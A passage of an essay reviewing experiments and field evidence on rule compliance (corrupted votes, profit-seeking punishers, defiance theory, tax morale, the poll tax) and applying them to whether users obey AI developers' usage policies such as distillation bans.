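In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022), the participants made the rule themselves, and the researchers interfered with how they made it. Each group of 100 people entered a lottery for a £100 prize. Half would get ten tickets each and the other half none. Before learning which half they were in, they all decided whether they would give three of their tickets to someone with none. About 61 per cent said yes.

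They then voted on a code of conduct for a second round. It would tell everybody either to give or not to give, but nobody would enforce it. In one group, the majority simply won. In the other three, participants learned after voting that the vote wasn't as fair as it had seemed:

- They had to pay 20 pence for their vote to count.
- They could earn 20 pence by switching their vote to the other side.
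- Only votes from people with a household income above £40,000 would count.

Participants then said what they would do under each code. After the fair vote, 85 per cent said they would follow a code that told them to give. The three kinds of interference lowered this share by 9 to 12 percentage points. The effect was largest among people who had kept their tickets in the first round, whose compliance fell from 66 per cent to about 43 per cent. These were the people who needed persuading, since the others were willing to give anyway.

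When a coin flip chose the code for a later group, 75 per cent would follow an instruction to give. Corrupting the vote therefore did about as much damage as not holding one. Apffelstaedt and Freundt traced most of the damage to people losing their own vote or believing that the interference had distorted the result. The interference never changed which code won, but participants didn't know that.

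By contrast, interference with the vote made no difference, on average, to whether people followed the code that told them not to give. About 70 per cent would follow it after a fair vote, and just as many would when it was chosen by a coin flip. People seem to have followed this code largely because they expected others to, and a corrupt vote didn't change that expectation. If programmers avoid forbidden distillation mainly because their colleagues do, a scandal at OpenAI might barely affect their compliance. But the experiments on bad examples suggest that it could decline quickly once some of those colleagues started distilling.

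### Why the experiments disagree

Suspicion affected behaviour in two of these experiments but hardly at all in the coins task. The most likely reason is that the rule in that task had no purpose. Whoever chose it gained nothing when people waited for a plus sign, so there was no motive to suspect. Suri and colleagues note that participants may have found it hard to see why anyone would make such a rule. A restriction that takes away a dollar, by contrast, makes people wonder about the other person's motives. AI developers' rules are usually more like that restriction, because users can easily imagine a selfish reason for them.

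The experiments also measured different kinds of resistance. Participants who paid 10 cents to remove a restriction didn't break any rule, because the experimenters had given them that option. In the coins task, the only way to resist was to disobey, and the instructions used the word "rule", which may itself discourage disobedience. A person might therefore resent a developer's restriction enough to pay for a competitor's model, but still not break the developer's terms. If so, distrust will lead more customers to leave than to break the terms.

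The two experiments also used different political labels. Suri and colleagues point out that "Trump lover" and "Trump hater" are more emotional than "Republican" and "Democrat", and may have provoked a stronger reaction. This is possible, but partisan feeling was intense in both experiments, and the difference in the rules seems more important.

The voting experiment also suggests that people can object to how a rule was made, even when they have no quarrel with a particular person. Participants voted, then learned that their vote might not count. AI users have no vote on usage policies, so they are closer to the participants whose code was chosen by a coin flip, and they have no trust in a fair vote to lose. A company that invited its users to help write a policy might gain some compliance, but would probably lose it if people discovered that the company had ignored them. The corrupt votes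 did no worse than the coin flip, which is mildly reassuring for a company that wants to try consultation, though the experiment could have missed a moderate backlash because it had only 100 people in each group.

None of these experiments tested how participants behave after learning that the person who made the rule had broken it. Researchers could easily add this to the coins task by telling some participants that the rule-setter had kept all 20 coins when it was his turn. Comparing their behaviour with that of people who had seen an ordinary participant do the same would show whether hypocrisy does more harm than any other bad example. Until someone runs such an experiment, the argument that a rule-maker's hypocrisy reduces compliance must combine evidence about distrust, bad examples and unfair procedures.

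### Hypocritical managers and corrupt enforcers

Researchers have used workplace surveys to study people in authority who don't practise what they preach. *Behavioral Pathways Linking Hypocritical Leadership to Knowledge Hiding in Healthcare* (Ullah, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 nurses at a hospital in Pakistan in three rounds. Perceived hypocrisy in leaders was associated with more rudeness and cheating at work, but had no clear direct link to whether nurses withheld knowledge from colleagues. This is weak evidence about causes, because a badly run ward could produce both hypocrisy and cheating.

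*Improving compliance around protected areas through fair administration of rules* (Ibbett, Dorward and colleagues, 2024) is more informative, although its experiment relies on imagined situations. The researchers interviewed 229 people living near a national park in Indonesia and 217 near protected areas in Tanzania. Each person heard a randomly assigned description in which rangers were either likely or unlikely to take a small bribe from anyone they caught, and neighbours broke the rules either often or rarely. The researchers then asked how willing the person would be to follow the rules.

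In Indonesia, people were much less willing to follow the rules if the rangers were likely to take bribes, and their neighbours' behaviour made no clear difference. In Tanzania, people were less willing if their neighbours often broke the rules, but bribery had no clear effect. This may be because Tanzanians had more faith in the rules to begin with. In Tanzania, 96 per cent of those interviewed agreed that the rules were fair and consistent with the law, compared with 71 per cent in Indonesia. If this explains the difference, corrupt enforcement does the most damage where people already doubt the rules. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and two places are too few to test this explanation.

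The Indonesian result also has a simpler explanation. Getting caught is cheaper when a ranger takes a small bribe, so even someone with no feelings about fairness would have less reason to obey. The experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of legitimacy. A better test would describe rangers who fine villagers in full but let their own relatives hunt. The villagers' risk would be unchanged, so any drop in willingness to obey would have to come from the double standard or from the example it set.

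In another part of the study, people judged how fairly rangers had treated various offenders. Participants in both countries considered bribery the least fair outcome. The Indonesians also thought it especially unfair when a powerful person got only a warning or no penalty, or when an outsider escaped punishment. AI developers may face similar objections when they enforce usage policies. A large customer can presumably negotiate an exception to OpenAI's distillation ban more easily than a student can. The exception may be justified, for example because the customer has stronger safeguards. But if OpenAI doesn't explain its reasons, a student whose account it has closed could easily conclude that the ban applies only to people without money.

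## Rules that benefit the rule-maker, and deliberate defiance

A student who decides that a distillation ban applies only to people without money may still obey it, or she may break it because she now despises the company that imposed it. The best evidence on whether suspicion leads to such defiance comes from experiments on penalties and rules that benefit whoever imposes them.

### Telling defiance from other violations

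Suppose a university bans electric heaters from its offices to prevent fires, and four lecturers have one. Ruth never saw the notice. Omar read it, believes it doesn't cover his oil-filled radiator, and says so to anyone who asks. Jean knows the ban covers her heater and hides it under her desk because she is cold. Piotr obeyed the ban for a year, then saw a heater in the vice-chancellor's office, bought one of his own and put it by the open door.

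Ruth does not know about the rule, Omar honestly disagrees about what it means, Jean evades it and Piotr defies it. An email to all staff would stop Ruth, and a clearer notice might stop Omar. Inspections would stop Jean but might only annoy Piotr, who might give up his heater if the vice-chancellor did the same. Piotr may also have mixed motives, since his office is presumably as cold as Jean's and the vice-chancellor's heater may have given him an excuse to use his own.

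One possible sign of defiance is crowding out, when people who used to do the right thing unprompted stop once they are threatened with a penalty. But crowding out can also happen because a fine makes people treat a moral question as a purchase, so they pay and carry on with a clear conscience. A penalty from a greedy enforcer can also persuade them that the act wasn't very bad.

Defiance may also appear in behavior the rule doesn't cover. *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency* describes "related boomerang effects", in which people respond to a ban by doing something similar that they can still do, such as smoking more when drugs are banned. A developer that counted only violations of its distillation clause would miss a customer who obeyed the clause but stopped checking the model's medical advice.

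### Three theories of defiance

Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, set out to explain why punishment makes some people offend less, makes others offend more and leaves the rest as they were. He defined defiance as an increase in offending caused by "a proud, shameless reaction" to punishment, and thought that it required four conditions:

- The offender thinks the punishment is unfair.
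- He feels that it brands him as a bad person.
- He has weak ties to the community that punishes him.
- He refuses to feel ashamed.

Someone with strong ties who accepts the shame should be less likely to reoffend, even if the punishment was unfair. If he has strong ties but refuses the shame, the punishment should make no difference. An offender with weak ties who feels ashamed should carry on as before or offend somewhat less.

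Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, ran one of the first tests of defiance theory, on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945, all of whom had had contact with the police. They call the results promising. But they treated a man as refusing shame if he said that he hadn't feared anything after his first police contact, such as how his family or employer would react. He might have been unafraid because he was sure that nobody would find out. They also measured reoffending by later police contacts, which partly depend on whom the police choose to watch.

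Most users of an AI model have weak ties to its developer, which is one of Sherman's conditions for defiance. But his theory is about people who have been punished, and the developer has never punished most users. John Braithwaite (2018) extends the idea, arguing that even the threat of punishment sometimes provokes defiance and makes crime more likely.

In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), Valerie Braithwaite studied people's attitudes to an authority, whether or not it had punished them. She used national surveys of Australians from 2000, 2002 and 2005 to identify five "motivational postures", or ways people position themselves towards the tax office. Some are committed to paying, and some capitulate because refusing is too much trouble. Resistant taxpayers complain about the tax office and hope it will improve. Disengaged taxpayers ignore it, and game players look for ways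 round the law.

She concludes that there are two kinds of defiance. In resistant defiance, people want an authority to use its power more fairly. In dismissive defiance, they don't think it should have that power, and they express this through disengagement or game playing. The same person can feel both, and can move from one to the other if complaints don't bring change. Both are attitudes, though, and someone who resents the tax office may still pay in full.

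The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a simpler explanation in 1966. According to *Reactance Theory*, when people believe they have a freedom and it is threatened, they feel reactance, an urge to restore it, and the forbidden act becomes more attractive. Reactance is stronger when the freedom is important and the threat is severe. In an early experiment, Thomas Hammock and Brehm let children believe that they could choose between candy bars, then threatened that freedom. Brehm's theory predicts that a child will want the forbidden bar more, even if the adult who forbids it is honest.

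The theories lead to different predictions about what would happen if a developer admitted to a double standard and began to follow its own rule, but still applied the rule to users. Sherman would expect the people it had punished to find their punishment fairer, which should make them less defiant. Valerie Braithwaite would expect resistant users to soften, but not dismissive ones, who think no company should control what they do with answers they have paid for. Brehm would expect little change, because users would be no freer than before.

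How people feel about a restriction seems to depend on the motives and reasons behind it, as well as on the loss of freedom. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on changes to smart-thermostat settings, people who received a transparent justification reported less anger than people who received an opaque one, by about 0.3 standard deviations. However, people who are angry about a restriction may still comply with it.

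### Penalties that pay the punisher

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, paired students recruited at the University of Bonn as investors and trustees and gave each ten units of money. The investor could send the trustee up to ten units, which the experimenters tripled, and ask for a certain amount back. The trustee then decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could also threaten a fine of four units if the trustee returned less than requested. The investor didn't receive the fine, but he could use the threat to get more money back.

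Trustees returned on average 41 per cent of the tripled sum when no fine was possible, 30 per cent when the investor threatened a fine, and 48 per cent when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. Threatening a fine also left investors worse off, with 9.2 units on average compared with 13.8 for those who chose not to.

Threatening a fine did more damage when the investor demanded a large share. When investors demanded so much that they would have ended up richer than the trustee, trustees returned 22 per cent of the money if the investor had threatened a fine and 60 per cent if not. When investors asked for no more than an equal split, the figures were 35 and 43 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only 15 investors chose not to threaten a fine, so the 60 per cent figure comes from a handful of people. The investors who threatened fines had also sent less money,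 which gave trustees another reason to return less. But when Fehr and Rockenbach took the size of the transfer and the demand into account, the threat still cost investors about 4.6 units.

An enforcer's profit can also make a penalty less informative. A driver who gets a speeding ticket in a town that depends on fines learns little about whether she was driving dangerously. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when participants knew an enforcer could profit, they no longer took punishment as a sign that somebody had broken a norm, and punishment influenced their behaviour much less. This could reduce compliance without making anyone defiant, because people may not learn from the penalty that the act is wrong.

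Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested whether people cooperate less when punishers profit. A participant with $20 could keep it or give half to a stranger, and a third participant could then take $5 or $10 from her, depending on the version. Some punishers received a bonus whenever they took money. In the first experiment, with 950 people, about 58 per cent shared with no punisher, 59 per cent with an unpaid punisher and 49 per cent with a paid one. The odds of sharing were about a third lower with a paid punisher than with none.

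Combining four experiments with 3,099 people, Alam and Rai estimate that paying the punisher cut a participant's odds of sharing by about 80 per cent. Most of the sharing decisions came from games that lasted many rounds, so the ten-point fall in the first experiment is a better guide to what people do when they encounter a rule once.

Someone who knew how punishers behaved and cared only about money would have had slightly more reason to share with a paid punisher than with an unpaid one, yet participants shared less with paid punishers from the first round. In the second experiment, paid punishers took money from 23 per cent of people who had shared and 72 per cent of people who had kept everything. Unpaid punishers took money from 8 per cent and 51 per cent, respectively. Sharing therefore lowered the risk of losing money by 49 percentage points with a paid punisher and 43 points with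 an unpaid one. Participants might still have shared less because they expected a paid punisher to take their money whatever they did.

In the third experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the punishers to take money from everyone who kept it all and from nobody who shared. Sharing became more common over eight rounds, but the gap between paid and unpaid punishers never closed, so good behaviour by a profit-making enforcer didn't undo the initial suspicion in that time.

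Sharing recovered when the researchers changed the rules so that punishers could take money only from people who had kept everything. Their estimates imply that this restriction roughly tripled the odds of sharing when the punisher was paid and raised them by about half when he wasn't. The gap between paid and unpaid punishers disappeared. Participants seem to have objected more to the punisher's freedom to punish anyone than to his profit. They may also have learned from the restriction what the punishment was for, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

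Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services they studied clearly states which violations lead to which penalty. A customer who doubts an AI developer's motives and can't tell what would get her account closed is in much the same position as someone facing a paid punisher who can decide freely when to punish.

People who impose penalties may not notice the harm the penalties do. In the Bonn experiment, about two-thirds of investors threatened a fine, and about the same share did so in a second round, after seeing how badly the threat had worked. Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose what kind of punisher they wanted, if any, and 42.5 per cent chose a paid one. Those who chose a paid punisher with the harsher penalty could expect almost 20 per cent less money than with no punisher.

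### Leaders who sacrifice and leaders who don't

A leader's reputation for selfishness may weaken even a sensible rule. In *When rules really make a difference*, Mulder and Nelissen (2010) asked 135 visitors to a Dutch library to imagine living in a fishing village where they caught 14 kilos of catfish a month. The village leader either paid for local amenities out of his own pocket or kept raising taxes and put himself first. In some versions, he limited everyone to 10 kilos. The limit reduced the planned catch from 13.9 to 10.9 kilos under the generous leader, but only from 13.3 to 12.5 under the selfish one, a drop that could be due to chance.

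In a second study, 122 students imagined they worked in a struggling shop and their boss had cut the usual half-hour break to 15 minutes. When the boss was there to watch, students planned short breaks whether he was caring or selfish. When he was away, those with a caring boss planned breaks of about 17 minutes, and those with a selfish boss about 25.

The third study was the only one in which participants made a real choice. Each could take up to ten lottery tickets from a common pool, and the researchers doubled whatever was left and shared it out equally. Participants believed that their leader had given either all or none of his money to another group in an earlier game. Without a rule, they took 5.2 tickets on average under the generous leader and 7.2 under the selfish one. When the leader told them to take none but said he wouldn't check, they took 2.1 under the generous leader and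 6.9 under the selfish one.

The difference looks large, but the test of whether the rule's effect depended on the leader was inconclusive (p = 0.13). If the difference is real, it matters for the argument about hypocrisy, because the selfish leader was asking others for a sacrifice much like one he had refused to make. He was an unusual hypocrite, though, because he had openly said that he was looking after himself. People seem mostly to have ignored his rule, which hardly changed what they did but didn't make them take more tickets either. Mulder and Nelissen say their results can't rule out that some rebellion occurred.

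### The same fee for different beneficiaries

Fehr and Rockenbach's investors chose their own demands, and Alam and Rai's paid punishers were more likely to punish. In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) ran a cleaner test, in which a fee cost the person facing it the same amount whoever it was meant to benefit. They recruited people in the United Kingdom through an online research platform and analysed data from 883 of them.

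Participants played in groups of three. One participant, the agent, chose between two projects. The communal project paid everyone £8. The exclusive project paid £12 each to the agent and one other person, and £6 to the third. Before the agent chose, another participant, the principal, decided whether to charge the two people who gained from the exclusive project a fee of £2 each.

In the self-serving version, the exclusive project left out the principal, so he could use the fee to protect his own income. In the other version, it left out a bystander who made no decisions, so the principal gained from the exclusive project and the fee would cost him £2 too. In both versions, the agent earned £8 from the communal project and £10 from the exclusive one after paying the fee. A purely selfish agent would therefore always choose the exclusive project.

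Each agent said what she would do with the fee and without it. The self-serving fee barely changed the share of agents choosing the communal project, which went from 47.2 to 47.9 per cent. The fee that protected a bystander raised the share from 38.5 to 55.4 per cent.

The self-serving fee changed some agents' choices, but the changes nearly cancelled out. It led 14.1 per cent of agents to switch to the communal project and 13.4 per cent (about 19 of 142) to abandon it. The fee that protected a bystander led 20.9 per cent to switch to the project and 4.1 per cent (6 of 148) to abandon it. The self-serving fee turned away over a quarter of the agents who would otherwise have chosen the communal project, but this estimate is rough because so few people switched.

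To find out why, Nosenzo and colleagues asked the participants who would later play the bystander, before they knew their role, to rate how appropriate each project was from 1 to 5. The stigma of the exclusive project is the difference between the two projects' ratings. When participants gave their own views, the self-serving fee cut this stigma from 1.75 to 0.73, while the fee that protected a bystander barely changed it, from 1.44 to 1.38. When they guessed what other people would think, the self-serving fee again cut the stigma, from 1.76 to 0.62, while the other fee raised it from 1.11 to 1.41.

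Greed may not be the whole explanation. With a fee, the shares choosing the communal project were 47.9 and 55.4 per cent, a gap of 7.5 points. Without a fee, the gap was 8.7 points in the opposite direction, so more than half of the contrast between the two fees comes from what agents did when there was no fee. A principal who could have protected himself and didn't may have seemed generous, and some agents may have rewarded him, as the Bonn trustees rewarded investors who made no threat. A principal who didn't protect a bystander had not earned a reward. Some of the 13.4 per cent may therefore have been rewarding the principal's restraint rather than defying his greed.

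The exclusive project could also benefit people besides the agent. It paid the group £30 in total, compared with £24 for the communal project, and in the self-serving version it made the bystander richer, so an agent who ignored the fee could tell herself that she was helping somebody. Distillers can make a similar argument if they give the public a cheaper model.

### How a fee can make a complier defect

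Nosenzo and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. An agent who chooses the exclusive project gains £4, pays the fee and feels some discomfort at doing what others disapprove of. Her net gain is

4 − f − kS

where f is the fee in pounds, S is the stigma, and k is how strongly she feels about breaking norms. She chooses the exclusive project if the result is positive. The fee makes that project less attractive by £2, but it can also change the stigma.

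Take an agent with k = 2.5, who dislikes one point of stigma as much as losing £2.50. Using the measured personal views, her net gain from the exclusive project is:

| Version | Without the fee | With the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Fee protects the principal | 4 − 0 − 2.5 × 1.75 = −0.375 | 4 − 2 − 2.5 × 0.73 = 0.175 |
| Fee protects a bystander | 4 − 0 − 2.5 × 1.44 = 0.4 | 4 − 2 − 2.5 × 1.38 = −1.45 |

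The self-serving fee turns her from a complier into a defector. It costs her £2 but removes stigma she would pay £2.55 to avoid, so the exclusive project becomes more attractive. The fee that protects a bystander makes the project less attractive, because it also costs her £2 but leaves nearly all the stigma in place.

The calculation is only an illustration, because ratings of appropriateness aren't money and nobody measured k. With these stigma figures, the self-serving fee backfires only on people whose k is between about 2.29 and 2.74. People who care less about norms than this choose the exclusive project with or without the fee, and people who care more never choose it. The averages also imply that a self-serving fee would win no one over, but it won over 14.1 per cent of agents. People must have differed in how much stigma they saw, as the wide spread of the ratings suggests.

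In the model, small penalties are the most likely to backfire. An agent complies without a fee if the stigma of defecting costs her at least £4, and defects with the fee if the stigma costs her less than £4 minus the fee. A £2 fee can therefore backfire only if it removes more than half of the stigma, and a £1 fee only if it removes more than a quarter. A fee above £4 can't backfire because it removes the whole material gain. Developers catch few of the people who misuse a downloaded AI model, so the expected penalty is small and even a modest loss of stigma could outweigh it.

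### What carries over to AI

Most of these experiments varied who gained from a penalty, and none had the rule-maker break his own rule. They are therefore evidence about self-serving rules rather than hypocrisy, since a developer can profit from a rule it follows. Hypocrisy might reduce compliance more, because a double standard can insult people as well as make them suspect greed. It might also reduce compliance less, if the developer gains no advantage over its users by breaking the rule. Mulder and Nelissen's third study comes closest to testing hypocrisy, but its result was inconclusive.

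AI developers don't usually collect fines, either. When a developer closes a paying fraudster's account, it gives up revenue to protect strangers, much like the principal who paid £2 to protect a bystander. When it closes a rival's account, it also protects its own sales. Resentment of a ban on rivals could spread to the rules against fraud. Valerie Braithwaite describes research in which Australians whose employers withheld money for their university fees cheated on their tax to make up for it. They may just have wanted the money back, but her example suggests that a company should look for effects of an unpopular rule other than violations of that rule.

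Many AI safety rules benefit both the developer and the public, whereas each fee in the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues protected one person. Two results suggest that people tolerate mixed motives fairly well. In the Bonn experiment, an investor who threatened a fine to get a fair share of the money did little clear damage, and the large losses came when he wanted more than half. In the lottery game, even a generous leader stood to gain from his own rule, because he received a share of whatever people left in the pool, but his rule still worked. A developer that profits from a distillation ban may therefore face little resistance if the ban is no broader than safety requires and the company has visibly given something up for safety before.

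The stakes in the experiments were tiny. Nosenzo and colleagues paid out the earnings of only one participant in twenty, so the £4 that tempted the agent was worth about 20 pence on average. In their model, a change in stigma affects the choices only of people who are close to indifferent. If the material gain were £40 instead of £4, the agent with k = 2.5 would choose the exclusive project regardless of how the fee affected its stigma. A company that can save millions by copying a model is probably in the same position, and its view of OpenAI's motives will hardly matter. The programmer who wants a model to grade a few answers is much closer to indifferent, so if hypocrisy changes anyone's behaviour, it will change the behaviour of people like her.

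About three-quarters of agents made the same choice with and without the fee, whichever version they were in. They had to state both choices at once, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. Even so, the self-serving fee backfired on only 9 more people in every hundred than the other fee did, and some of those may have been rewarding restraint. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a developer's selfishness will turn large numbers of well-behaved users into deliberate rule-breakers. They better support a more modest prediction that, where enforcement is weak, fewer people will voluntarily follow a restriction if they see it as serving its maker than if they see it as protecting others. Some of those who don't comply will probably be acting in defiance, as a few of the 19 agents seem to have been, but most will be people who would have followed a rule they believed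 in and see no reason to follow this one.

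## Tax morale and software piracy

Participants in laboratory games can gain a few pounds at most by breaking a rule, and the games are short. Evidence on tax evasion and software piracy comes from people who break rules for years with more money at stake, and who often say that the rules, or the people behind them, are unfair.

### Why people pay tax they could evade

Suppose a plumber does a job for £400 in cash and would save £100 by leaving it off his tax return. There is a 2 per cent chance that the tax office finds out and makes him pay the £100 plus a £200 fine. The expected cost of cheating is only £6, so a plumber who cared only about money would cheat. Many plumbers declare such jobs anyway. Economists explain this partly by tax morale, the willingness to pay tax for reasons other than enforcement.

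In a 2014 review, the economists Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal listed five things that "tax morale" can mean. People may pay because they would feel guilty about cheating, because they get schools and hospitals in return, because their friends pay, or because they grew up somewhere that people took tax seriously. They may also pay because they overestimate their chance of being audited, and a researcher who mistakes this misplaced fear for conscience will overestimate how much compliance is voluntary. Government hypocrisy would probably do most harm to the second motive, paying in return for services, since people may stop when they think officials aren't keeping their side of the bargain.

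Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008), in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, proposed a "slippery slope" framework in which compliance depends on the tax authority's power and on taxpayers' trust in it. Power, the ability to catch and punish evaders, produces enforced compliance through fear. Trust produces voluntary cooperation, which Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher (2014), in *Cooperative tax compliance*, trace to a felt obligation to contribute one's share. Either power or trust can keep compliance high without much help from the other, but compliance falls when both are low.

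The framework implies that distrust does the most damage to an authority that can't see what people are doing. A tax office that gets a copy of every payslip can collect the money even if taxpayers dislike it. Power and trust can also affect each other. Catching a rich tax cheat in an audit may reassure honest taxpayers, but treating a confused plumber as a criminal may make him and his friends trust the office less.

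Some of the support for the framework comes from questionnaires. Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2015), in *Testing the "slippery slope framework" among self-employed taxpayers*, surveyed 476 people and found that those who thought the tax system's procedures and distribution of the burden were fair reported more voluntary compliance. This is a weak test, because people who like to think of themselves as honest citizens may rate both the tax system and their own compliance favorably.

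### How much opportunity explains

The US Internal Revenue Service has estimated that Americans fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but more than half of the income about which the agency gets little or no information from anyone else. Self-employed people may be less honest than employees to begin with, but a fiftyfold difference in honesty is hard to believe, so most of the gap must come from their greater opportunity to underreport.

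Swiss evidence supports the same conclusion. Under the automatic exchange of information, countries send one another details of bank accounts held abroad, so taxpayers can expect their home tax office to learn of secret foreign accounts. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) examines people in the canton of Bern who confessed to tax evasion under an amnesty. The law calls these confessions voluntary disclosures, but the exchange had forced seven in ten of the people to come forward, apparently because they were about to be caught.

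Opportunity also helps explain tax evasion by the very rich. According to the American Economic Association, the economists Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman used leaked documents to estimate that the richest 0.01 per cent of households in Norway, Sweden and Denmark avoided about a quarter of their tax through shell companies and offshore accounts. Few nurses in those countries could do the same with their salaries, even if they resented the government.

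When a bank or employer reports someone's income, there is little compliance left for tax morale to explain. There is more when nobody else reports the income, as with plumbers paid in cash, because people still report a good part of it even though the expected fine is often small. Most users of downloaded AI models are in a similar position, since no equivalent of a bank or employer reports their use to the developer.

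### The poll tax

In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced Britain's local property tax with a poll tax, which charged nearly every adult in an area the same amount. A cleaner in a rented room owed as much as a banker in a mansion. Many people thought this was unfair, protests followed, and in 1993 the government went back to a tax based on property.

In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019) used records for 1980 to 2009 from all 346 councils in England and Wales to measure evasion as the share of tax due that the councils failed to collect. Evasion averaged just under 3 per cent in the 1980s and between 10 and 15 per cent under the hated poll tax. In the first two years after the poll tax's abolition, it was still 6.3 per cent, more than twice its 1980s level.

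A simple model shows how a grievance could outlive its cause. In simplified notation, a person evades if

x > m + i + r

where x is the tax she would save, m is the expected penalty, i is her own reluctance to cheat, and r is what evasion would cost her reputation. An unfair tax lowers i for those who resent it, and more of them evade. Evasion then looks less shameful, so r falls for everyone, and a neighbour who never minded the tax may stop paying too. When the government repeals the tax, i recovers at once. But people find out only after a delay how many others are evading, so r recovers slowly.

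Suppose, with invented numbers, evasion in one town jumps by 10 percentage points and 70 per cent of the excess carries over each year. Evasion would be 7 points above normal a year after repeal, 1.7 points after five years, and 0.3 points after ten. Towns with bigger jumps would stay above the others throughout.

Besley and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they divided the councils into two groups by how much poll tax went unpaid, after allowing for differences in income, politics, housing and the size of the bill. The two groups had looked alike in the 1980s, but from 1993 to 2002 evasion stayed significantly higher in the group where more people had refused or failed to pay the poll tax. They put the total loss at almost £5 billion in 2009 prices, half of it after the poll tax had ended. That figure counts all evasion above the 1980s average, including any caused by the early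 1990s recession.

The same councils also collected taxes from businesses, and evasion of those taxes didn't follow the same path. This is evidence against the obvious rival explanation, that some councils were bad at collecting the new tax and took ten years to improve. Labour councils may also have been reluctant to pursue people for a Conservative tax, but the pattern remained when Besley and colleagues accounted for Labour control. Their third check is less convincing. Within councils, more enforcement went with less evasion, which they take as a sign that rising enforcement didn't drive the recovery. But the same correlation would appear if a council gradually pursued more people and collected more tax as a result.

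It is harder to be sure that resentment caused the original jump. Nobody measured people's motives, and non-payment alone doesn't show whether someone was angry about the tax or couldn't afford it. The poll tax applied to renters, students and unemployed people who had never paid the old tax directly, though students and the unemployed owed only a fifth of the full amount. Evasion was higher where the tax was higher and incomes were lower, as we would expect if some people couldn't afford to pay. Public protest shows that some of the non-payment was defiance, but it doesn't show how much.

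The slow recovery is the more useful finding for rule-makers, because it suggests that replacing an unfair rule with a fairer one doesn't immediately restore compliance. However, the poll tax was unfair without being hypocritical, since the ministers who introduced it had to pay it too.

### Distrust of the government

A change of president alters many Americans' feelings about the federal government without changing a given taxpayer's chance of being audited. *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion* (Cullen, Turner and Washington, 2021) therefore compared strongly partisan counties when their own party won or lost the presidency. When their party won, taxpayers reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide and made fewer suspect claims for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The tax authority also started fewer audits, and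 fewer audits found additional tax owed.

People whose party has just won may feel optimistic and expand their businesses, which would raise their reported income even if they were no more honest. But optimism doesn't explain why they would make fewer suspect claims, or why auditors would find fewer people owing tax. Views of taxation and public spending also became more favourable. This is some of the best evidence that attitudes to an authority affect compliance when real money is at stake. *The politics of tax evasion* (2021), an American Economic Association podcast page about the research, describes evasion as partly "a form of political protest". Some evasion may be protest, but people whose party loses may also just feel less guilty about keeping their money.

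In the coins task described earlier, party had almost no effect, perhaps partly because participants had no public spending to object to. But party doesn't always matter much even in taxation. In an earlier field experiment by Nathan and others on why American homeowners protest their property tax bills, fairness and the hassle of filing a protest mattered a good deal, and partisan identity only a little. A dispute over a home's value probably reminds people less of the president than a federal tax return does.

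A case from Brazil is closer to hypocrisy, because the people who spent the tax money were the ones breaking the rules. The federal government audited randomly chosen municipalities and published the results. *Revealed Corruption, Taxation, and Fiscal Accountability* (Timmons and Garfias, 2015) reports that a municipality's property tax revenue rose after a clean report and fell as revealed corruption increased, at least in the short run.

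This is what reciprocity would predict. A resident who learns that the mayor is stealing finds out that she gets less for her taxes, and she may decide to pay less. The audits were assigned at random but corruption was not, so payments may also have fallen because corrupt town halls are bad at sending out bills or fell into disarray after they were exposed. Disarray makes the increase after clean reports harder to explain, which suggests that good news about an authority can also raise compliance.

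### When the rich are caught

In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, revealed how wealthy people around the world hid their money. Ordinary taxpayers might have reacted by wanting the rich to pay more, or by concluding that only fools pay tax, and there is better evidence for the first reaction. *Top Income Tax Evasion and Redistribution Preferences* (2019) compares views before and after the leak in two surveys, a British one that followed the same households and one covering 22 European countries. Stated support for redistribution rose by 2 to 3.3 per cent, and people who want the government to take more from the rich still have some faith in taxation.

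The leaks also seem to have frightened other users of tax havens. *Spillover Effects of Offshore Leaks* (2023), a preliminary draft, reports that deposits and investments flowing into a haven fell after it appeared in a leak, with larger falls for havens that appeared more prominently. Some of the money may have moved to other havens. Even so, people who read that others had been caught apparently responded more to the risk of being caught than to the bad example.

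Neither finding shows whether the scandal made ordinary people less honest. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2022), in *The Propagation of Unethical Behaviours*, tested this on just over 4,000 Italians. They first asked economists in Italy how much income different groups hid. The estimates varied so widely that the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that certain economists thought the richest group hid around 65 per cent of its income, and tell others that certain economists thought it hid around 25 per cent. They did the same for the poorest group.

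Each participant then watched a video of a die roll and reported the number, earning extra money for reporting a six. Wealthier participants cheated more after hearing that evasion was worse among the rich than among the poor. Martinangeli and Windsteiger also found that people who came to believe there was more evasion among the rich trusted others less.

The people who reacted by lying were wealthier Italians who had heard about evaders like themselves, which looks more like following one's peers than like defiance. If resentment of rich evaders had caused the lying, poorer Italians should have lied most. The lying also cost the researchers money, not the Italian state, so it is only an indirect measure of what people would do on a tax return.

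*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports an experiment in Dallas County, Texas, that tracked whether homeowners appealed their tax bills by arguing that the county had overvalued their homes. Appeals are legal, but the rich make far more of them. In 2021, 49 per cent of households with homes worth over $1.9 million appealed, compared with 8 per cent of those with homes worth about $200,000 to $249,000.

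The researchers surveyed 3,681 homeowners a few weeks before the deadline and told a random half of them how often the richest 1 per cent appealed. Others, also chosen at random, learned how often people with similar homes appealed or how much money an appeal would probably save. The researchers then used county records to see who appealed.

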